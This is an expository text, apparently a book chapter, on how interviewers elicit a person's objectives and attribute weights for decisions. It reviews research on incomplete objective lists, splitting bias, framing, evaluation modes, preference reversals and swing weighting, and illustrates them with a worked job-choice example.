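All these counts of omissions are accurate only if a person who ticks an objective already had it. The supplied list may instead have created the objective, if she ticked it only because it was on the page and sounded sensible. "Allows me to meet interesting people," for example, is hard to reject, even for someone who has never cared whom she met at work.

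Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and had no reason to pad their answers, and that people would be unlikely to rate an objective as highly important if they had ticked it for show. The anonymity point is weak because in two of the studies the researchers e-mailed each student a personal list. Better evidence comes from a decoy objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which the internship students rated along with the others several days later. No student had mentioned it, and it was not on the supplied list. It averaged 2.9 out of 9, while a genuine objective that only five students had ticked averaged 4.7, so the students were clearly not approving everything they read. But someone who came to care about an objective on reading it would also rate it highly a few days later. The decoy therefore rules out careless ticking but doesn't show whether the students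 cared about the objectives before reading them.

Prompts that show no objectives can help separate the two readings. Students in the internship experiment rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28), but most had just read that the objectives people miss are equally important, so their ratings are poor evidence here. A smaller experiment in the 2010 paper avoids this problem. Twenty doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then saw category headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added what they could. A week later, those who had added anything rated the additions at 7.3 on average and their original objectives at 7.7.

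These students eventually ticked an average of 21.9 items on the supplied list, 12.3 of which had been missing from their first attempt. They had already added 2.9 of those 12.3 when given only the headings. The students may have held that quarter of the missing objectives all along, though a heading can prompt people to invent objectives as well as remember them. They listed the rest only after seeing them written out, so they may have held them already or adopted them on reading the list. When psychologists ask people to recall a list of words a second time, they know the words were once in memory because they had people learn them. Nobody has such a record for objectives, unless the person wrote about the decision earlier.

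Whether to include an objective that appears only when someone reads it from a list depends on the purpose. For a forecast, it should usually be left out, because the person will make the real choice without the list. For design, the person may adopt the new objective, provided she still wants it after thinking about it, but the interviewer shouldn't tell her that it was hers all along. The interviewer also shouldn't promise her a better decision, because Bond and colleagues acknowledge that their studies give no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse choices.

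### When one attribute becomes several

A longer list can also distort a judgement. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, described using three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from overall judgements of the options.

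An invented example shows how this can change a decision. A woman comparing two jobs gives 100 points to pay, 80 to commuting and 60 to interesting work. Out of a total of 240, these are weights of 42%, 33% and 25%. The interviewer then splits commuting into travel time and fares. If her view hasn't changed, she should divide the 80 points between them, perhaps 50 and 30. Instead she gives 70 to time and 50 to fares, which seem reasonable beside the points for pay and interest. The total is now 280, and commuting has 43% of it while pay has 36%. Suppose the first job is best on pay and worst on commuting, the second is the reverse, and they are equally interesting. The recommendation switches from the first job to the second, even though the jobs and her circumstances are the same.

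*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* offers the explanation that the numbers people give reflect how they rank the attributes more than how strongly they prefer them, and dividing each number by the total then carries the error into every weight. In its experiment, splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, people start from equal weights and adjust too little. With four attributes, each would start at 25%, so the two commuting attributes would start with half the total.

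Group averages can make such effects look more uniform than they are. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages tend towards equal weights even when individuals' weights are very unequal. If one person splits 80 to 20 and another 20 to 80, the average is 50 to 50, though neither person weights them equally. But splitting also affects individuals' weights. When researchers trained people to avoid this bias in a task about regulating a lake and river system, most university students succeeded, while nearly all local residents still gave more total weight to whatever had more sub-attributes. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, add that some students had treated the task as a calculation exercise. Their success may therefore be weak evidence of how people weight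 things they care about.

For years, almost all the evidence came from experiments. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised that nobody had reported such biases in real applications, though they believed the risk existed. Marttunen and colleagues later examined 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions. In most of these projects, people weighted the broad headings first and then divided each heading's weight among its attributes, and here the bias was in the opposite direction. In 71% of 103 suitable sets, attributes under the smallest heading had a higher average weight than those under the largest.

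Suppose one heading covers two attributes, another covers five, and all seven matter equally. The larger heading should then get two and a half times the weight of the smaller. If someone weights the headings equally, each attribute in the small group gets 25% and each in the large group gets 10%. The 71% can't all count as error, because we can't tell from real projects what weights people should have given, and an analyst may put something important, such as cost, under its own heading. People weren't simply weighting the main headings equally either, since the lowest and highest weights averaged 0.15 and 0.43. Still, an interviewer can't avoid the problem just by grouping the attributes.

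A list can also be too long. In the projects with more than 15 attributes, 71% of the attributes received a weight of 0.05 or less. In three projects with 17 to 27 attributes, the five to eight least important attributes together weighed as much as the most important one. So after lengthening the list, an interviewer has to shorten it before asking for weights.

### An order of work

Bond and colleagues recommend that people list their own objectives before seeing anyone else's. The steps below, in order, build on that advice for someone choosing between two jobs.

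1. **Free listing.** She writes down everything she wants from the decision, before seeing examples or rereading the job advertisements. If every entry concerns money, or the list merely repeats what the advertisements mention, she has probably stopped too soon.

2. **Prompts.** The interviewer explains that most people miss about half and asks her to roughly double the list. Headings such as "short term" and "long term", or "personal" and "professional", can help once she runs dry. If she adds nothing, she may not believe that anything is missing. If her additions merely reword earlier entries, the target was too high.

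3. **A supplied list.** Only now does she see objectives gathered from other people who have faced the same choice, or suggested by a language model. The interviewer includes a decoy or two that should matter little to her and marks which objectives she named unaided, which followed a prompt and which she ticked. A person who ticks nearly everything, decoys included, is agreeing with the list, and her ticks say little about what she wants.

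4. **Removal of duplicates.** For each objective the interviewer asks why it matters. If "enhances my résumé" and "a respected company" both matter only because they lead to a better job later, she merges them under that aim, which would otherwise count twice. An objective that matters only as a means to another can help in thinking up options, but it should not receive a weight of its own. Bond and colleagues suggest that a set of 30 objectives might leave only five for a formal comparison. To see whether the grouping still affects the answer, the interviewer can ask for rough weights with commuting as one attribute and again with time and fares apart. Commuting should get the same total both times. If it doesn't, the person should see both results and decide how much commuting matters as a whole, before swing weighting begins.

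5. **Confirmation.** A few days later she reads the shortened list and strikes out whatever she no longer wants to count. For each objective she had only ticked, she says what difference it would make between the two jobs, or recalls a time when it mattered to her. An objective she can't explain, or doesn't miss when the interviewer leaves it out, probably came from the list. She should also look for anything that got lost in the merging. If the comparison later favours a job and she objects for a reason that appears nowhere on the list, the list is still incomplete, and the interviewer should add the reason before asking for the weights again.

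## Presenting the question from more than one perspective

Once a person has accepted a list of objectives, the interviewer can ask her for a judgement. The wording of the question, the order in which it raises considerations, whether it shows the options together or separately, and the kind of reply it calls for can each shift her answer. An interviewer who asks in only one way therefore partly determines the answer. Asking in several equivalent ways at least shows how much the answer depends on how the question is asked.

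For a settled preference, that part should be small. Schulze, McClelland and colleagues (1993), in *Improving Accuracy and Reducing Cost of Environmental Benefit Assessments*, call such preferences "crystallized", a term from survey research. They also describe an experiment in which participants said what they would pay to avoid tasting a bitter liquid. When participants had only read a description, their answers averaged $2.60, with a standard deviation of about $4. After a taste, the average was $2.27 and the standard deviation about $2.25. An auction then lowered the average to $1.95 but didn't narrow the spread further. Tasting the liquid seems to have made the values more settled, but interviewers can't give people a similar sample of a restored wetland.

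### Gains and losses in the wording

The same fact often has a positive description and a negative one. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, cite a study in which people's liking for minced beef depended on whether it was labelled 90% lean or 10% fat. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people choose between a health programme with a certain result and a gamble. Most choose the certain result when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as lives lost. Gregory and colleagues add that people accept a certain loss more readily when it is called "insurance".

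Weber and Johnson's explanation is that each description makes different features easier to recall. They also mention work by Craig McKenzie, who argues that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. For instance, people may call a glass half empty because it used to be full. If he is right, a respondent who reacts to the wording may be responding to what she takes to be a hint, which is sensible in conversation. The interviewer can avoid hinting by stating both outcomes together, for example that of 100 patients, 90 survive the operation and 10 die.

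The starting point is harder to neutralise. Suppose a woman is comparing a job that pays $60,000 and has an hour's commute each way with one that pays $54,000 and has a 20-minute commute each way. The second job looks like a loss of $6,000 a year if she starts from the first, and the first looks like a loss of 80 minutes a day if she starts from the second. She holds neither job, so there is no reason to prefer either starting point, and the interviewer should describe the choice from both.

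Slovic sees a use for the freedom to choose how to describe a situation. Someone with $5,600 in the bank who misplaces a $100 bill may feel better if she thinks of herself as having $5,500. This is good advice about a loss that has already happened, but before a decision, picking the more comfortable description makes it easy to talk oneself into a choice.

### The order in which reasons come to mind

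Weber and Johnson argue that people construct preferences from memory. On their account, a person who has to value an object asks herself a series of questions, usually without noticing. She tends to finish one kind of question before starting the next, so she may look for everything good about the object before looking for anything bad. Recalling the first set of reasons temporarily suppresses the competing ones, much as hearing your old phone number can make you forget the new one just as you are about to recall it.

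This account became known as query theory. It implies that a task can change the price a person gives by changing which question they consider first. The owner of a house thinks first of its good points when she sets a selling price, while a buyer may start with the faults. The owner then recalls fewer of the faults, and the buyer fewer of the good points.

Stephen Hoch tested the effect of order in the 1980s. He asked people for reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not, and varied which they gave first. People gave more reasons in response to the first request, and those reasons had more influence on whether they predicted that they would buy. When Hoch added a delay between listing the reasons and making the prediction, the first set no longer interfered with the second, and the second set counted for more.

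Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan later applied the idea to prices for coffee mugs. People who own a mug typically demand at least twice as much to give it up as people without one would accept in cash instead of a mug. The usual explanation is that people weigh losses more than gains. When the researchers reversed the order in which both groups considered their reasons, the gap disappeared. They also produced a similar gap among people who owned no mug by changing only the order. If loss aversion were a fixed feature of people's preferences, reordering the reasons should not have removed its effect on the price.

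Reversing the order will not help when a reason is missing from both lists. In mug experiments in Weber and Johnson's laboratory, buyers and sellers said much more about the mug than about the money, and they almost never mentioned what else the money could buy. Weber and Johnson suggest that memory is poorly organised for recalling what a given sum could buy. Most people can quickly name a rough price for a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago but take much longer to name something that costs $400. So an interviewer who asks about payment should ask the respondent to name two or three other uses for the same sum.

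Another of their examples has weaker support. Citing a 1993 paper, they say that people picking one of three CDs think first of the merits, while people rejecting one think first of the faults. *Accentuation and compatibility* reports a close replication of the 1993 experiments with 1,026 participants. Of eight problems, two showed effects like the original ones, two showed opposite effects and four showed none. Asking "which would you turn down?" is therefore an unreliable way to get people to think of the faults first, and it is better to ask for the reasons directly.

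### Options seen alone or side by side

A person can also judge an option by itself or next to another. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated this difference by keeping the type of reply the same. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were looking for a second-hand music dictionary and planned to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students priced both, and others saw and priced only one. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

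| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while a student who sees both learns that one has twice as many entries and gives the cover little weight.

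The side-by-side difference was highly significant, but the difference between students who saw only one dictionary was not (p = 0.10). In Hsee's second experiment, 112 students set salaries for two programmers, one with excellent grades and little experience in the relevant computer language, the other with mediocre grades and a lot of experience. This time, students who saw only one candidate paid clearly more for good grades, while the advantage of experience in the side-by-side version was only marginal. The reversal as a whole was significant in both experiments. Students in the second also said they had a better idea of what a grade average meant than of what it meant to have written 10 or 70 programs.

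Later work supports the part of the effect found in separate evaluation better than the part found in joint evaluation. In 1998 Hsee reported that people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued a small one that overfilled its cup more than a larger one that left its cup partly empty. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk by researchers who repeated three of the 1998 experiments with 403 participants, reports that the preference for the lesser option appeared in all three. Support was weaker for the supposedly obvious finding that people prefer the greater option when they see both. An interviewer therefore can't count on showing the options side by side to correct an odd judgement.

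Researchers often settle how goods are displayed through their survey method rather than by deliberate choice. Alevy and List point out that one common way to survey people about environmental goods presents the goods together, while another presents each in isolation. Researchers who pick a method for convenience may also be picking which attributes respondents can judge.

### Choosing, pricing and matching

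The form of the reply affects the preferences people express, even when the options stay the same. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods such as cameras and video recorders. People's answers were relatively favourable to the consumer goods when they stated what they would pay for each improvement, but relatively favourable to cleaner air when they chose between the two. This difference appeared even when the choice was about which improvement they would pay more for, so that both replies concerned payment.

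Irwin and colleagues attribute this to two effects. The first, compatibility, is that an attribute counts for more when people answer on the same scale. People know a camera's price, so a question about dollars brings it to mind. Experiments with bets support this, since 41% of answers reversed when the prizes were money, but only 24% did when they were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass.

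The second effect, prominence, is that the most important attribute counts for more in a choice than in other kinds of response. Slovic describes an experiment on two road-safety programmes, in which programme X saved more lives than programme Y but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive, a procedure called matching. If X costs $55 million and someone writes that it would be as good as Y at $40 million, she implies that X is too expensive at its actual price. By that reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured X. Slovic and his colleagues think this happens because people avoid trade-offs. People can choose by lives saved alone, but to fill in a missing number they have to weigh lives against money.

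The road-safety result is easier to interpret than the air-quality result. In the air-quality study, as Gregory and colleagues describe it, people priced each improvement by itself but chose between two, so both the display and the type of response changed. In the road-safety matching task, people saw both programmes, as they did when choosing. An interviewer who gets different answers from two versions of a question will learn more if the versions differ in only one feature.

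None of this means that the choice reveals the true preference and the price is a mistake. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman wrote that people "overprice" a bet, they meant only that the price was too high to be consistent with the choice.

### What several versions do to one person

Seeing a question in several forms may not stop the form from influencing people's answers. Much of the evidence for that influence comes from people who answered in two ways. The respondents who reversed between clean air and a computer had each given both answers. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. About three-quarters chose the earlier payment, about three-quarters put a higher price on the later one, and more than half reversed. In a 1975 study by Slovic, people adjusted pairs of options until they were equally good, then chose between them in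 a later session. The choices should have split roughly evenly, but people tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute.

These people answered twice without anyone pointing out the conflict, so the studies show only that answering in two forms is not enough. Hoch's experiment comes closer to a balanced interview because everyone considered reasons on both sides before making a prediction, but the order in which they considered those reasons still affected their predictions.

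Researchers can average out the effect of order across a group by having half the respondents begin with reasons for buying and half with reasons against. That may be enough for a public survey. But each respondent still leans towards what she considered first, so averaging doesn't help someone choosing a job.

Averaging one person's answers works less well, because the result depends on how many questions of each kind the interviewer happens to include. If a single student had given all four of the dictionary prices, her average would be $21.50 for the tidy dictionary and $23.50 for the torn one. If the interviewer had shown her each dictionary alone three times and the pair once, the averages would be $22.75 for the tidy dictionary and $21.75 for the torn one, which reverses their order.

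A more promising method is to ask people to "consider the opposite", so that they start with the side they would normally reach last. Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff thought that people asked how sure they are of an answer look first for reasons why it is right. According to Weber and Johnson, people became less overconfident when they first listed reasons why the answer might be wrong. The method has also reduced bias in prices. Students who considered whether their selling price for a bet was above or below a number taken from their Social Security number gave prices biased towards that number. This bias was much smaller among people who first listed reasons why such a number might be irrelevant.

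In both cases the researchers knew which way the bias ran, because overconfidence has a direction and a Social Security number has nothing to do with a bet. For a choice between two jobs, the interviewer often won't know which side the person neglects, and reversing one order just gives another. One remedy follows from Hoch's results, though it would need its own test. The interviewer could collect the two lists on different days, starting from opposite sides, and have the person decide with both lists in front of her so that she doesn't have to recall either.

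Agreement between versions also needs some caution because, as Weber and Johnson stress, asking a question can change what people later remember and do. In one line of studies, asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases over the following months by about a third. A second answer may therefore match the first only because the first question helped to form it, and waiting a few days between versions may not remove that effect.

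Hearing several versions of the question may also leave a person less sure of her answer, as Kahneman expected of people who see their answers conflict. This does not necessarily mean the design has failed. If she was confident only because she had heard one version, her doubt is closer to the truth, and the interviewer should not push her to resolve it just to finish the form.

### When the versions still disagree

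The woman with two job offers chooses the one with the short commute. But when the interviewer asks what salary would make that job exactly as good as the other, she says $56,000. That job pays $54,000, so by her own figure she should choose the one with the long commute.

The interviewer can begin by asking for reasons, and should do so for both answers. Slovic similarly suggests that patients and doctors might weigh different justifications together until the patient has a rationale she can live with, which may protect her from regret later. He adds that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. A reason should count if it concerns the jobs, such as being home before the children are asleep, but not if it concerns the question, such as having picked a round number.

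However, asking for reasons may favor the choice over the price. Slovic thinks people chose cleaner air over a computer partly because the reasons for it sound nobler. People are also poor at noticing what influenced them. The students in the Social Security experiment denied that the number had affected their prices. So if the woman can't think of any way the question swayed her, that is only weak evidence that it didn't.

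If she stands by both answers, the interviewer can record the value of the shorter commute as a range, from the $4,000 a year implied by her matching answer to the $6,000 or more implied by her choice. A range is often enough to settle a decision. If the second employer raised the offer to $57,000, the gap would be $3,000 and both answers would favour the short commute. Her preference is unclear only if the gap is between $4,000 and the largest she would accept. Schulze and colleagues recommend similar openness in surveys where some people refuse to name a payment. They would report two averages, one that counts each refusal as zero and one that uses a predicted amount. Suppose 65 people out of 100 offer $100 on average, and a statistical model predicts $80 for the other 35. The survey then reports $65 and $93, and readers can see how much the result depends on the treatment of refusals.

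Sometimes one version fits the decision better, and the interviewer can say which and why. Context-matching applies to forecasts, so if the shop will stock only one dictionary, people should see only one. The choice of version is harder for design. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) discusses Cass Sunstein's example of two candidates for Congress. The first would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the second would create 1,000 and has a clean record. People who see one candidate at a time tend to rate the second higher, while those who see both tend to prefer the first. A voter choosing between them has good reason to look at both, because the number of jobs means little without a comparison.

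Comparing options can also exaggerate the differences between them. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues start from the idea that people usually compare options when choosing but then live with only one. They repeated an experiment in which people predicted how happy they would be after selling different numbers of copies of a book. People who saw the numbers side by side expected the difference between 80 and 160 copies to affect their happiness more than predictions made for each number separately implied. Differences in kind did not produce the same exaggeration. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the separate predictions may also have been wrong.

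A person who will live with only one option may still need to compare it with others, because what matters is whether the difference will affect her once the comparison is over. The owner of a music dictionary never sees the one she left in the shop, but she notices every time a word is missing. The woman with the two job offers can picture an ordinary Tuesday in one job, do the same for the other on a different day, and then ask whether she would notice the $6,000 or the 80 minutes. If she settles on the version of the question that made the commute look more important, the interviewer should record that version, the one she set aside and the reason for her choice.

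## Asking for trade-offs

A job seeker can list everything she wants, consider the offers from several perspectives, and still never decide how much pay she would give up for a shorter commute. When a survey interviewer asks her, she may avoid the question because it is unpleasant. If she answers, she may rely too heavily on whichever attribute stands out, or ignore how much of each attribute is at stake.

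### Painful trade-offs

Mary Frances Luce studied the unpleasantness of trade-offs in *Choosing to avoid* (1998). Her example is a car buyer who has to decide how much safety to give up for other benefits. Luce argued that people cope with such decisions partly by picking an option that lets them avoid the comparison, such as keeping the car they have. *Notes on (Luce 1998)*, a summary by Chen Xing, adds that she compared emotionally charged attributes such as safety with milder ones such as styling, and asked some participants to imagine the consequences vividly. In her two experiments, people chose the avoidant option more often when the decision was more emotionally charged. In the first experiment, those who chose it reported less negative emotion afterwards.

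In the second experiment, longer response times went with more avoidance. People who wanted to save effort should have answered quickly, so laziness does not explain the avoidance well. An interviewer may therefore not get someone to make a trade-off by telling her to take her time. Vivid imagining strengthened the effect, which is a problem for the advice to picture an ordinary Tuesday in each job. If the trade-off is painful, she should probably picture the jobs in one sitting and weigh them in another.

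The woman's present job may be better than both offers, so the interviewer can't treat every decision to stay in it as avoidance. It is better to list the present job as a third option, with its own pay and commute, and have her judge all three on the same attributes.

### Adding up a job

A trade-off needs a common scale. The weighted sum from the Lake Michigan procedure provides one. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, writes this additive value model as follows:

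v(a) = k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + … + kₙvₙ(a).

Here v(a) is the total value of option a. Each vᵢ(a) scores the option on one attribute, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. Each kᵢ is a weight, and the weights sum to 1. A weight is therefore the value of going from the worst level of an attribute to the best, and it has no meaning until someone specifies those two levels.

Swing weighting gets the weights by asking about those changes. Suppose the woman's two offers differ in pay, commute and days a week she can work at home. She and the interviewer agree on ranges of €40,000 to €60,000 for pay, 60 to 10 minutes each way for the commute, and 0 to 4 days for working at home. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that she values each attribute linearly, so a rise from €40,000 to €45,000 is worth as much to her as one from €55,000 to €60,000.

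The interviewer asks her to imagine a job with the worst level of every attribute: €40,000 in pay, an hour's commute each way, and no days at home. She is then asked which one attribute she would improve to its best level. She picks the commute, so its swing from worst to best gets 100 points. She gives the pay swing 80 points, meaning it matters four-fifths as much, and the home-working swing 20. Dividing each number by the total of 200 gives the weights.

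| | Range | Points | Weight | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | €40,000 to €60,000 | 80 | 0.4 | €60,000, scores 1 | €45,000, scores 0.25 |
| Commute each way | 60 to 10 minutes | 100 | 0.5 | 60 minutes, scores 0 | 20 minutes, scores 0.8 |
| Days at home | 0 to 4 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 days, scores 0.5 | 0 days, scores 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Job A gets 0.4 for pay, nothing for the commute and 0.05 for the days at home. Job B gets 0.1 for pay and 0.4 for the commute, so it scores slightly higher overall.

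The weights can also be converted into money. The commute swing is worth 0.5 and covers 50 minutes, so each minute is worth 0.01. The pay swing is worth 0.4 and covers €20,000, so 0.01 is worth €500. Her answers therefore imply that she would give up €500 a year to shorten the commute by one minute each way, and €1,250 a year for one more day a week at home. Job B's lead of 0.05 is worth €2,500 a year.

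These prices are easier to dispute than the weights. Few people can say whether a weight of 0.5 is too much for commuting. But a minute each way adds up to a little over seven hours across 220 working days, so the woman is paying about €68 for each hour of travel she avoids, and she may well be able to say whether that is too much.

### When the range changes

Now suppose the interviewer extends the pay range to €80,000, to leave room for negotiation. The pay swing has doubled from €20,000 to €40,000, so it should get 160 points, and the total becomes 280. The new weights are 0.571 for pay, 0.357 for the commute and 0.071 for home-working. Pay now has the largest weight, although the woman hasn't changed her mind. A minute of commuting is still worth €500, since 0.357 / 50 ≈ 500 × 0.571 / 40,000.

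If she keeps the old weights, she values a minute at €1,000 without knowing it. Suppose the employer offering Job A raises the salary to €70,000. With the correct weights, Job A scores 0.464 and Job B scores 0.357. With the old weights, Job A scores 0.35 and Job B scores 0.45, so she turns down the job she would prefer.

People do make this mistake. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) reports that Ralph Keeney has called it "the most common critical mistake", and describes a test by Gregory Fischer, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). People weighted a difference in starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against a difference in holiday. The holiday ranged from 10 to 20 days for some and from 5 to 25 for others, so its weight relative to salary should have been twice as high for the second group. When people assigned importance weights,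 it was no higher. Swing weights and direct trade-offs, in which people lowered the top salary until the two differences mattered equally, did respond to the range, but too little.

Researchers score this adjustment from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Monat lists Fischer's results as 0.12 for importance weights, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. In another experiment, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also found more adjustment with swing weights and trade-offs than with direct ratios or the analytic hierarchy process, which builds weights from pairwise comparisons of importance.

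Fischer's explanation is that weights respond to ranges when the task makes people compare a change in one attribute with a change in another. The question "How important is pay?" doesn't require that comparison. Earlier, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights just because the listed options change. If so, the woman who says pay matters most is thinking of the pay differences she has encountered in her life, and the error comes from the analyst applying her weight to a different range.

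Monat takes the second view and illustrates it with three cars. An Accord costs $16,100, a Saturn $16,000 and a Cavalier $15,900. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the analyst scores each attribute from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, the Cavalier scores 7 and the Accord 3, although the Accord costs only $200 more and is better on everything else. With fully adjusted weights, the Accord wins easily. With the weights Monat calculates for an adjustment of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

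Monat designed his example to go wrong by giving it a dominant attribute on which the options barely differ. He accepts that in many cases adjusting too little doesn't change the choice, and it doesn't in the job example. If the woman raises the pay swing to 130 points instead of 160, she values a minute at about €615 and still picks Job A at €70,000.

His remedy is to let people keep their importance weights and to set the ends of each scale from their own experience. A television buyer might set $4,000 as an excellent price and $6,000 as a terrible one, so that sets costing $5,050 and $5,200 score nearly the same. This would work if people had those ranges in mind when they gave their weights. But *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tried weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better than the others. For the jobs, it seems safer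 to state the ranges, ask about swings and then show her the price of a minute.

Baron describes another method, which he and a colleague tested on public goods. A survey usually fixes one change, such as a 10% cut in the purchase of land for national parks, and asks how much extra tax people would pay to prevent it. They instead asked respondents to supply both a tax and a percentage they would find equivalent, and the answers were more sensitive to amounts. The woman could likewise name a pay rise and a saving in minutes that would matter equally to her. She would then have to think about two quantities at once, neither supplied by the interviewer.

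Answers to questions about payment show the same insensitivity. In a study of car safety devices that Baron cites, people would pay on average only 20% more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. If they would pay $100 for the smaller cut, they would pay $120 for the larger one. The price of each 1-in-100,000 reduction would then fall from $25 to $10, so an analyst would have no single rate for pricing other reductions.

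### The attribute that stands out

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic reported the prominence effect in 1988, using the road-safety experiment in which people favoured the life-saving programme far more often when choosing than when matching. They explained the effect partly by how easy it is to justify a choice based on the most important attribute.

Later experiments showed that the effect isn't limited to choice. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people also favoured the option with the better leading attribute when they judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other. The effect was weaker when they matched options or gave each a value in money, and ratings fell in between. The paper explained this as a difference between qualitative and quantitative tasks. In 1999 *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposed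 that the difference depends instead on whether people are trying to tell options apart or make them equal. Three studies supported this second account and extended the effect to more tasks, including some that decision analysts use widely. So asking for numbers may not prevent the effect if the person is still trying to tell the options apart. Swing weighting has elements of both kinds of task, since the woman first decides which swing matters most and then judges how much of it each of the others is worth.

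In Fischer's 1995 experiments, trade-off questions produced weights at least as sensitive to attribute ranges as swing weights were. The problem is that they gave the most important attribute more weight than either swing weights or direct ratings did, which is surprising if matching corrects the prominence effect. The compatibility effect may explain this result, because people answered the trade-off questions by adjusting salary, the more important attribute.

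Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, demonstrated the compatibility effect by asking people to express somebody else's preferences. Eighty MBA students worked for an imaginary company that sold ski trips. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each level of price, slope quality, snow, travel time and night life, so the researchers knew the right answer to every question. The students practised on seven choices and nine matching problems. In one matching problem, they had to say what price would make a trip with a 90% chance of good snow as valuable as a $300 trip with a 50% chance. The computer then gave the answer, $570, and graded their accuracy.

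After this training, the students rated trips, chose among three at a time, and matched pairs. Ratings were quick and followed the company's values fairly well, but they gave too much weight to bad features, and choices gave those features even more. Matching had few biases, but students gave far too much weight to the attribute they were filling in. The students didn't have to form a preference, so all of the error came from expressing one.

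Questions that always ask for money can greatly distort the answers. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods. In one of these, the pricing-out method, people state how much money each change is worth. Huber and colleagues report that this method gave price ten times as much weight as the other three did.

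Baron found a similar pattern in shopping decisions. He asked 53 people about a CD player that cost about $100 and a television that cost three times as much. In some questions they named the most they would pay to avoid an hour of travel, and in others the longest they would travel to save a given sum.

| What people named | Value of an hour, CD player | Value of an hour, television |
|---|---|---|
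| The most they would pay to cut travel by an hour | $15.68 | $29.44 |
| The longest they would travel to save about 18% of the price | $39.56 | $76.02 |

An hour was worth about two and a half times as much when people gave their answers in hours rather than money. They may have given extra weight to the attribute they filled in, but they may also have disliked losing whatever they were giving up, and the design can't separate these explanations. An hour was also worth nearly twice as much when the purchase was a television, although the money came from the same budget. Baron thinks people judge a saving as a proportion of the price. Someone comparing salaries could easily do the same and treat €500 as trivial because it is less than 1% of her pay.

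An interviewer can guard against both problems fairly easily. She can ask the woman what salary would make a job with an hour's commute as good as one paying €45,000 with a 20-minute commute, and separately what commute would make a job paying €60,000 as good as the €45,000 one. Someone who values a minute of commuting at €500 should answer €65,000 and 50 minutes, if none of the jobs includes days at home. The interviewer can also describe the difference in pay as a sum the woman would spend on something, so that the woman doesn't compare it with her whole salary.

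### Two oyster managers

Anderson and Clemen tried to turn these lessons into a procedure in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (2013). They suspected that people make errors partly because an analyst's questions are as new to them as the decision. So they had the two oyster managers train on unrelated problems and practise on a familiar decision before facing the real one.

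The order makes sense because, by the third stage, only the decision should be unfamiliar. In the training stage, the participant applies values that the analyst supplies, as the ski agents did, so the analyst knows the right answers and can see whether the participant has misunderstood the task. In the practice stage, the participant applies her own values to a decision she knows well.

The two managers' weights appeared free of the prominence effect, which is slight evidence that the effect can be avoided. Their results also show that working professionals can complete the procedure, but two people are too few to show how often it succeeds. If half of all trained people still overweighted the leading attribute, two managers picked at random would both avoid doing so one time in four.

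Two managers are also too few to show that the training was responsible. A third of those who chose between the road-safety programmes went against the prominent attribute without training, and the managers might have done so too. The ski study tested the training step on more people and gives some reason to doubt that it works. Its 80 students had corrected practice in matching and still overweighted the attribute they filled in. However, their practice problems had two attributes while the real ones had five, and no stage of the study used a familiar decision of their own.

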